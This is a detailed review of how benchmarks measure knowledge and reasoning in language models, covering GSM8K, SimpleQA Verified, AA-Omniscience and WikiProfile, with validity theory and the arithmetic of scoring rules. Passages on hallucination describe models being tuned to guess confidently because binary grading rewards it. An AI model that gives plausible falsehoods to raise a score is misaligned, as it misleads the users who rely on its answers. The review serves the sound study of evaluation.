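# Proxy metrics for knowledge, reasoning, abstraction, value alignment and creativity in language models

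## What a proxy metric is and how its validity is judged

A proxy metric is a countable quantity that evaluators report in place of something they cannot observe. Evaluators cannot see directly how much a language model knows or how well it reasons, so they count things in its output and infer the ability from the count. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people for more than a century. They call the unobservable attribute a construct. A score's construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about the construct.

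Evaluators make this substitution for all five properties this report covers. For knowledge, they count the factual questions a model answers correctly. For reasoning, they have the model write out its chain of thought (the working before its final answer) several times and count how often the versions agree. For abstraction, the ability to carry a pattern from one case over to another, they usually measure the share of analogies the model completes correctly. For value alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people value, they use scores from a preference model, a second model that developers train on human comparisons to score the preferred response higher. For creativity, they use a diversity index, which measures how much a set of outputs differ from one another.

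### One score, from construct to claim

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. They wrote that even the largest models of the time struggled with reasoning that takes several steps. A typical problem might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many remain?" Developers can train on most of the problems but should keep the test set out of training. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) gives the size of the test set as 1,319 questions.

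*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show the steps from an ability to a claim about a model. The ability, or construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task used as a proxy for it is answering school word problems with a short free response. The metric is exact match, which means that a scoring program gives credit only if the model's final answer is identical to the reference answer. The last step is a claim based on the score, for instance that a model with a high score is good at mathematical reasoning.

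A score of 90% on GSM8K means that a model answered roughly 1,187 questions correctly. Any broader claim is an inference, and each step of that inference can fail. Exact match checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches 22 by a wrong route gets full credit. The task also mixes several skills. Cobbe and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator because arithmetic errors would otherwise have confounded the result. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, and they are concerned only when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". That seems about right, and it shows that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, since the same score can be much weaker evidence for a broad claim than for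 a narrow one.

### The terms of a language-model test

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a language model as a system that its developers optimise to predict the next word. More precisely, it predicts the next token, a short piece of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

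Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before each token is drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the more likely token's probability rises to about 0.94, and at *T* = 2 it falls to about 0.67. So the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and its score can depend on a setting unrelated to mathematics.

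A benchmark is a set of test items and a metric that researchers share so they can compare models on equal terms. Exact match is by far the most common metric. When an answer has no single correct form, as with an essay or a piece of advice, evaluators may prompt a large language model (LLM) to mark or compare other models' answers. Using an LLM grader is cheap, but the grader's own quirks can affect the score.

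### Kinds of validity

The vocabulary of validity comes from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe several ways to argue that a test is valid, which differ mainly in what the tester assumes.

To show content validity, the simplest kind, a tester defines the full set of items that matter and shows that the test samples it fairly. Problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators don't fairly sample calculation in general, because the exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with. This matters for language models. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the size of the numbers in GSM8K-type problems and found that arithmetic errors rose steadily as the numbers grew, so a score on small numbers is a poor guide to performance on large ones. Psychologists call this fault construct underrepresentation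 because the test leaves out part of the construct.

Criterion validity is how well test scores correlate with a result that the tester cares about for its own sake. It is called predictive validity when the result comes later and concurrent validity when both are available at about the same time. A benchmark of medical licensing questions would have criterion validity if the models that score higher on it also helped doctors more in practice. The doctors' results would be the criterion, and it wouldn't matter much whether the questions resembled clinical work.

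For something like reasoning, neither defence is enough, because there is no agreed universe of reasoning problems and no single outcome that settles who reasons well. Cronbach and Meehl reserved the term construct validity for this situation. Their worked example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition. They then suppose that X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation. That conclusion rests on all the correlations together, the near-zero ones as much as the high ones.

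Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned that style of argument into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct. For example, two mathematics benchmarks with different problems and answer formats should rank models similarly. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. A mathematics benchmark's rankings should match those of another mathematics benchmark more closely than those of a factual quiz. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to fifty-six AI benchmarks. Testers tend to look for convergent evidence and forget discriminant evidence, but a supposed reasoning test that agrees equally well with tests of everything else gives no reason to call its score "reasoning".

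The procedure needs at least two constructs and at least two methods, because any score reflects both the construct being measured and the method used to measure it. Agreement that comes from a shared format or grader is a method effect. Campbell and Fiske reprint a case from the 1930s in which researchers assessed schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word-association test. The ratings evidently tracked a general good or bad impression, and someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. The same mistake is possible when testing language models. If one LLM grader marks both "helpfulness" and "creativity" and gives longer answers higher scores, the two scores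 will rise together even if the two qualities are unrelated.

A prior question is whether a model has anything like reasoning for a test to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three answers from the philosophy of psychology. The causal account, which he takes from Denny Borsboom, requires that the attribute exist and cause the score. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, since research on their internal workings has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane requires only that the evidence support the intended reading of a score. He objects that it offers little help in saying what "reasoning" means. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's view, on which a construct gets its meaning from a network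 of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms are ever defined that way. Freiesleben replies that running another benchmark on the same models is easy, while psychologists struggle to give the same people many tests.

That reply is reasonable, but we can't determine from data alone which relations to expect. Freiesleben proposes taking these expectations from human psychology, which assumes that the abilities are related in models roughly as they are in people. He concedes that they may not be. The dispute has limited practical importance, because convergent and discriminant evidence is useful on any of these accounts.

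### Reliability

A test is reliable if its results are consistent, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, defining reliability as agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. A benchmark that gives a model 90% on every run is reliable, but it doesn't measure reasoning if the model has memorised the answers.

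The standard model from test theory is short. An observed score φ equals a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with θ, so averaging over more questions or more runs brings the result closer to the true score. If a model would answer 90% of all GSM8K-style questions correctly, its score on the test's 1,319 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319), or about 0.8 percentage points, from the choice of questions alone. The 95% interval is about 1.6 points either way, so a one-point lead on a leaderboard may be due to chance.

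Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this model is too kind to language models, because much of their error isn't random. They rewrite the equation for a single question *i* roughly as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where *s* is the shift due to the wording of the question, *r* the shift due to settings such as temperature, and *g* the shift due to the surrounding context, for instance standing instructions to the model. Repeating the test under the same conditions averages out ε and leaves the other three terms exactly where they were. The result is a very stable wrong number. How large the shifts are depends on the model. When *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with others of similar size, the rate of logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for the small model Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o. For two other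 small models it fell by 2 points.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can correlate with its construct until someone optimises the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Jo and Wilson's equation helps explain why this happens, though they do not apply it to Goodhart's law themselves. Among models that nobody tuned for a particular test, differences in φ may come mostly from differences in θ, in which case the score is informative. Once a developer tries to raise φ directly, they can do so by increasing any term on the right-hand side, and θ is often the hardest one to increase.

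Developers have reasons to try to influence benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

*TinyGSM* (2023) openly aimed at raising a benchmark score. It used GPT-3.5-turbo to generate a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions, and trained a small model on them. The model's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. It presumably became better at school word problems, but most of the other abilities that used to accompany such a score probably did not improve. Anyone who took 68% as a sign of a much larger and more broadly capable model would therefore be misled.

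Selection can do the same without any training. Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. If a company tests ten variants and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck. Bean and colleagues describe a slower version, requiring no bad faith, in which a whole field keeps the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and those techniques gradually come to fit it.

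Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks the link between a proxy and what it is meant to measure, even when nobody is optimising for the score. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination detector to four small models and flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the GSM8K samples, depending on the model. It then built a variant with the same wording and numbers but new definitions for the arithmetic operators, so that the text could not have been in any training set. The figure fell to 0.0% for every model. This drop is hard to explain without some leakage, but the paper's conclusion that memorisation is the only explanation left is slightly too strong, since the variant also changes the solutions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that an average score can rise because of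 real improvement, contamination or a test that has become too easy, and that only the answers to individual items can distinguish these causes.

### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

Bean and colleagues provide the best count so far of how often people who build benchmarks argue that those benchmarks are valid. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

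Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one (as with "harmlessness"). Just over half of the papers (53.4%) present some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which is the most worrying of the four figures given the error margins above.

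"Evidence" is also used loosely here, since it includes authors merely suggesting that their design captures users' intentions better than earlier ones did. Of the papers, 35.2% compare their results with those of similar benchmarks, which could provide convergent evidence. The reviewers also counted 31.2% as having a comparison to a more realistic setting, but most of these (119) are benchmarks that they considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers compared their scores with results from a more realistic setting, which is the comparison that criterion validity requires.

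The review itself has limits. It stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers care about most. In a trial, its automatic screening found 89% of the relevant papers, of which there were only nine. Bean and colleagues describe the agreement between reviewers as moderate. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 papers, and their mean kappa across 30 questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

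Agreement between reviewers varied widely around the mean. Kappa was 0.902 for whether scoring required access to a model's internals, but 0.317 for whether the definition of the phenomenon is contested and 0.305 for whether the authors assess their own validity. For whether a paper defines its phenomenon at all, kappa was 0.073. Two experts using the same codebook agreed on that question 53.7% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%, so the 78.2% is much less reliable than its decimal place suggests. The 16.0% for statistical methods has no agreement figure, but readers can check the papers for such methods themselves.

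## Factual question answering as a measure of knowledge

Evaluators who measure a model's knowledge by counting correct answers usually give it a closed-book test of short questions. The model can't use a search engine or documents, so it must answer from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call what it can recall this way parametric knowledge. Most problems with this measure come from how evaluators choose the questions and how they treat responses such as "I don't know".

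### SimpleQA and its three grades

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI that soon became the standard test of this kind. They made it difficult by collecting questions that GPT-4 sometimes answered incorrectly. Each question also had to have a single indisputable answer, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (24 June 1896), so that responses would be easy to mark.

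An LLM grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's revision of the test, includes the grader's instructions, which use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. The answer "Malia" is marked incorrect. A response that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child is marked not attempted. A response that names both children but adds that the model would need to double-check is marked correct.

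Overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and accuracy on attempted questions leaves out the ones it declined to answer. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so a model can't get a high F1 by answering only the few questions it is sure of.

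### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues thought SimpleQA was too noisy to show whether a model had really improved, so they removed questions in stages. After each stage, they recorded the F1 score of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro on the remaining questions.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
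| Near-duplicates out | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Sites that restrict AI crawlers out | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Answer types and topics balanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Questions with conflicting sources out | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Tolerance added to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions out | 1,000 | 55.6 |

SimpleQA's duplicates included 119 questions, 2.7% of the total, on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and eight on the codes of Indian transport offices. Haas and colleagues suspect that the question writers' incentives caused this; presumably a writer who had found an obscure page with a question GPT-4 couldn't answer looked for similar pages. A model whose training data included a good list of Colombian towns and their founding dates could gain almost three percentage points. Dates also made up 32.8% of the answers and people's names 24.1%, so a model that was unusually bad at dates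 would seem to know less than it did. Dates make up 22% of the answers in the revised set, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs of the test.

To find wrong labels, Haas and colleagues compared the reference answers with the cited web pages and with the answers of several models that could search. They corrected some labels and removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The error rate in the original set was probably lower. When choosing questions earlier, they had favoured ones that several models got wrong, and every well-informed model is marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong. Any test that selects for difficulty will collect bad labels this way unless someone checks them afterwards.

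The grader also made mistakes. Its original instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so it failed a model that put the 2018 visitors to Edinburgh Castle at 2,111,532 when the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues now attach a range to each number, mostly about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must still match exactly. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions. They also told the grader to count a list of possible answers as not attempted unless the model settles on one of them. They found the problem cases by having the grader mark each response ten times at a temperature of 2.0 and reading those that received inconsistent marks, a method that would miss an error the grader makes every time.

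### Questions chosen because models failed them

Cleaning had made the test easier, so in the last stage Haas and colleagues made it harder again by discarding 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, regardless of the questions' quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 58.4 to 55.6, about the drop expected from deleting 73 right answers from its results. Because the score depends on how hard the selectors tried to find questions that models would fail, it does not estimate the share of facts, even obscure ones, that Gemini can recall.

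Selection can also distort comparisons. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this filter and, earlier, to choose among similar questions. A model used to choose the questions is at a disadvantage on them, partly because some of its failures were chance errors that another run would have corrected. Between the original test and the revision, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points of F1. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. The pattern fits a selection penalty, although the other stages also changed the questions and may account for some of it.

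*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test of 2,104 questions on subjects that interest many users. To avoid selecting questions by the failures of the commercial models they planned to rank, Cheng and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, supplied the provisional answers used to decide which responses were wrong, and it also graded the final test. Three people checked each question and answer, and Cheng and colleagues report that a panel of graders from three companies produced the same rankings. The matching rankings address most of the concern about grading, but Gemini's provisional answers may still have biased which questions reached the human checkers.

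### What a guess is worth

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A attempts all of them and gets 50 right, while Model B attempts 60 and gets 45 right. A has the higher overall accuracy, 50% against 45%, but B is right on 75% of the questions it attempts, against A's 50%. B therefore has the higher F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two rates. B's F1 is 2 × 0.45 × 0.75 / (0.45 + 0.75), or 56.25 on a scale of 100, and A's is 50.

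The two models could have the same factual knowledge. If B guessed on the 40 questions it declined to answer and got 5 right, its results would match A's. A's five-point lead in accuracy would then come only from guessing more often.

F1 discourages such guesses up to a point. With *c* correct answers, *a* attempted questions and *N* questions in all, it simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (*c*/*N*) × (*c*/*a*) / (*c*/*N* + *c*/*a*) = 2*c* / (*N* + *a*)

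One more attempt adds 1 to *a* and, with probability *q*, adds 1 to *c*. The expected score is then 2(*c* + *q*) / (*N* + *a* + 1), which is higher than before if *q* exceeds *c* / (*N* + *a*), or half the current F1. B breaks even at a 28% chance of being right, so guesses that succeed one time in eight lower its score. A model with an F1 of 10 breaks even at 5%, and one with an F1 of 76 at 38%. F1 therefore gives weaker models more to gain from guessing, which is odd because a wrong birth date does the same harm however many other dates the model knows.

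Real models also change rank between accuracy and F1, as A and B do. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7% right. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, which put GPT-5 ahead on F1 by 59.7 to 57.6. The same reversal occurs on SimpleQA Verified, by smaller margins. On that benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right on about 54% of the questions they attempted, but GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the benchmark and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, so their accuracies were 50.9% and 19.2%. These figures don't show how much of that gap in accuracy comes from a difference in knowledge.

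In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring rules help to explain why models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They also trace some errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection of it. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. By their calculation, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining. Many SimpleQA questions are about facts of this kind.

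Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive later training because most benchmarks reward guessing. Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. A developer who tunes a model to do well on them is teaching it to guess when it is unsure. The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but a theoretical argument can't establish how much of the hallucination in actual models comes from it.

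They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary binary grading. For *t* = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3; the paper prints 2, apparently a slip. If A and B gave the same answers at every threshold, they would score as follows.

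| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | −90 |

B overtakes A once the penalty exceeds one seventh of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%, the success rate of A's extra guesses. At 0.9, both would have scored higher by answering nothing. The comparison is unfair if the prompt didn't state the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included there. A model that judges its own confidence well would answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and evaluators could check this by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) study a closely related intervention that states the rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt, without changing the model.

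### Knowledge or willingness to answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a penalty for wrong answers into a test of its own. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer, though it doesn't mention the size of the penalty. The score, which they call the Omniscience Index, is

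100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *u*)

where *c*, *p*, *i* and *u* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. Apart from the partial answers, this is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5, so A would score 0 and B would score 30. Of the 36 models in the original test only three scored above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. As Jackson and colleagues admit, a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

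General ability did not predict scores on the Omniscience Index well. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's Intelligence Index, then a composite of ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills, but did badly on the Omniscience Index because they gave so many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored higher than several models that beat it on general tasks. This is a form of discriminant evidence, because it suggests that the Omniscience Index measures something other than general ability.

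It is unclear whether the index measures knowledge. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16%, so GPT-5 knew more in the ordinary sense of the word, but Haiku had the higher index. Of the questions each model failed to get right, Haiku gave a wrong answer to 26% and GPT-5 to 81%, a figure Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. The index combines how much a model knows with how willing it is to answer, with each wrong answer cancelling one right answer. You can't tell from the total alone which of the two changed it. The hallucination rate has a similar weakness. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard had MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, in first place with a rate of 1%. A model can achieve that by declining nearly everything it can't answer, which is good behaviour but not evidence that it knows much.

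One defense of the mixture is that users care about it. Somebody looking up a drug dose is better off with a model that declines to answer than with one that makes up a number. Declining is less useful in a pub quiz, and no single weighting of errors against right answers can suit both uses. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of reliability for people who think one error cancels one right answer. For knowledge, the plain accuracy that Jackson and colleagues report beside it is a better measure, provided that the models being compared are about equally willing to answer.

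Epoch AI has dealt with refusals by asking models to guess. Since 27 August 2026, it has followed every SimpleQA Verified question with an instruction that describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With it, the average refusal rate across the models Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to under 1%. The earlier refusals count somewhat against Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models guess because leaderboards reward guessing, since Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same incentive to score well as its competitors.

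Epoch AI's design seems the best of these for measuring knowledge. If every model answers almost every question, differences in accuracy can hardly come from differences in willingness to answer. Blind luck adds little when the answer is an exact date or an unfamiliar person's name, and guesses that succeed more often than chance usually rest on partial knowledge. However, the score no longer shows whether a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Even a model that guesses freely may store facts it does not state.

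The new instruction also makes SimpleQA Verified scores harder to compare over time. In Haas and colleagues' September 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 of 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3. Epoch AI reports accuracy instead of F1, and it retired the scores it had measured without the instruction. Others have kept F1, including *Thomson* (2026), a model paper from August, which uses it on the grounds that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal". A 2026 score on this test can therefore be either an F1 or the accuracy of a model told to guess, and the two may differ widely for a cautious model.

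Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply, and its formula has not changed. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The highest accuracy is 68%, up from 39% in the original paper. Scores rose even though the new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one.

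The leaders also differ in the way A and B do. Carbon, which ranks first on the index, gave noticeably fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, which ranks third. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its index of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

### Contamination when memory is the subject

In a mathematics test, contamination lets a model recall an answer that it should have worked out. A test of memory, however, is meant to ask about facts that were in the model's training data. Cheng and colleagues require every answer in FACTS Parametric to appear in Wikipedia, which they assume is in every developer's training data. A wrong answer is then more likely to result from a failure of recall than from the fact being missing from the training data.

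Exposing a model to the items in a factual test spoils the test as a measure of knowledge. The 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified are useful only as a sample of a much larger number of similar facts. If a developer trains a model on the questions and their answers, the model does know the founding date of Tipacoque in Colombia, and the grader correctly gives it credit. But its score no longer indicates how many other founding dates it knows. This kind of contamination is hard to catch by reading responses because no single answer looks suspicious.

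Epoch AI suspects that leaked questions inflated the SimpleQA Verified score of Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A more systematic check is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. FACTS Parametric keeps half of its questions private. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of theirs, and when Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the benchmark, it compared the scores of 86 models on the two parts. The scores correlated at 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, whereas training on the public questions should have made them higher. This is good evidence that leaked questions aren't inflating scores across the board, though an average over 86 models could still miss inflation in one or two of them.

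Another approach is to write new questions for every test. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws entities at random from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. For each entity, the model is asked for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The model earns a point for each fact and one point if it abstains. There is no fixed set of questions to leak, but difficulty varies between runs, so the scores have to be adjusted using an estimate of how well known each entity is. This adjustment relies on a model of difficulty that could be wrong. Automatic marking is also less dependable for long answers. The stage that checks individual facts agreed with human judges 87.74% of the time.

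### Search tools and longer answers

With search switched on, the same questions only test whether a model can form a query and read the result. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and they advise using it only to measure parametric knowledge. A model that can search may also find the test itself, since the questions and answers are on the public web.

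Cheng and colleagues test models with search separately, using harder questions that often need several steps, and the ranking changes considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of 15 models when answering from memory (63.2%) but thirteenth with search (63.9%). GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory and 67.9% with search. Gemini's fall in rank may be partly due to the choice of questions, because parts of the search test excluded questions that Gemini models could answer. Even so, GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a closed-book score does not reliably predict how well a model will answer factual questions when it can look things up.

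Short factual questions have limits as a measure of knowledge even without search. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions individually and within longer queries. Models that could give Einstein's date of birth when asked only for that sometimes got it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a question's position in the query, and right and wrong answers tended to occur in runs. A closed-book score is therefore good evidence that a model can produce a fact when asked for it alone, but weaker evidence that it will get the fact right in an essay.

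## Facts a model stores but does not state

Suppose a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, and names a band other than Oasis, the correct answer. A closed-book test scores the error the same way whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to retrieve it. The difference matters to developers because more training data could supply a missing fact but might do little to help the model retrieve one it has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate the two kinds of error.

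### How WikiProfile classifies a fact

Each fact in WikiProfile links two things in a Wikipedia article, such as a band and a venue. A direct question asks for the one that comes later in the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first ("Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and wrote the questions. It dropped a fact if a Google search suggested that any of the fact's questions had several possible answers. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

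Two of the ten tasks test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its parameters. In one, the model is given the article up to the point where the answer appears and has to continue it. The other uses the same passage but ends with a direct question, because chat models don't always continue a text as expected. Four closed-book questions, two direct and two reverse, test whether the model knows the fact. The last four tasks repeat those questions in multiple-choice form.

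Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. "Thinking" here means writing a chain of thought first, either because the prompt asks for it or because the developer trained the model to do so. If an LLM grader marks *c* of the eight responses correct and *i* incorrect, the question's grade is

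*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

A model encodes a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on either of the two passage tasks, without thinking. It knows the fact only if *g* is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions. So a model that always names the Boardwalk as the venue but can't name Oasis when given the Boardwalk doesn't know the fact. The two criteria yield five profiles.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
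|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the passage or answer all four questions, even with thinking | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but can't answer all four questions, even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions | 21.5% | 14.9% |
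| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the passage but answers all four questions with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% |

In the last case, a model might store the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there, and infer the likely venue from them.

### What the models store and what they recall

The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts. Yet Gemini 3 Pro has encoded but can't directly recall 26% of all the facts, and for GPT-5 the figure is 34%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but its results section and per-model figures support 26–34%.) In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts they encoded but can't directly recall, and less than 20% of the facts they failed to encode.

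Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find a stored answer. The facts they tested need no multi-step reasoning, and thinking also made answers more consistent, which wouldn't happen if it only produced a wider variety of guesses. They concede that if a model hasn't encoded a fact, it may also lack the related facts from which it could infer the answer.

Their own results for Google's Gemma 3 models count against their claim that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and as a share of those, direct recall rose from about 6% to 47%.

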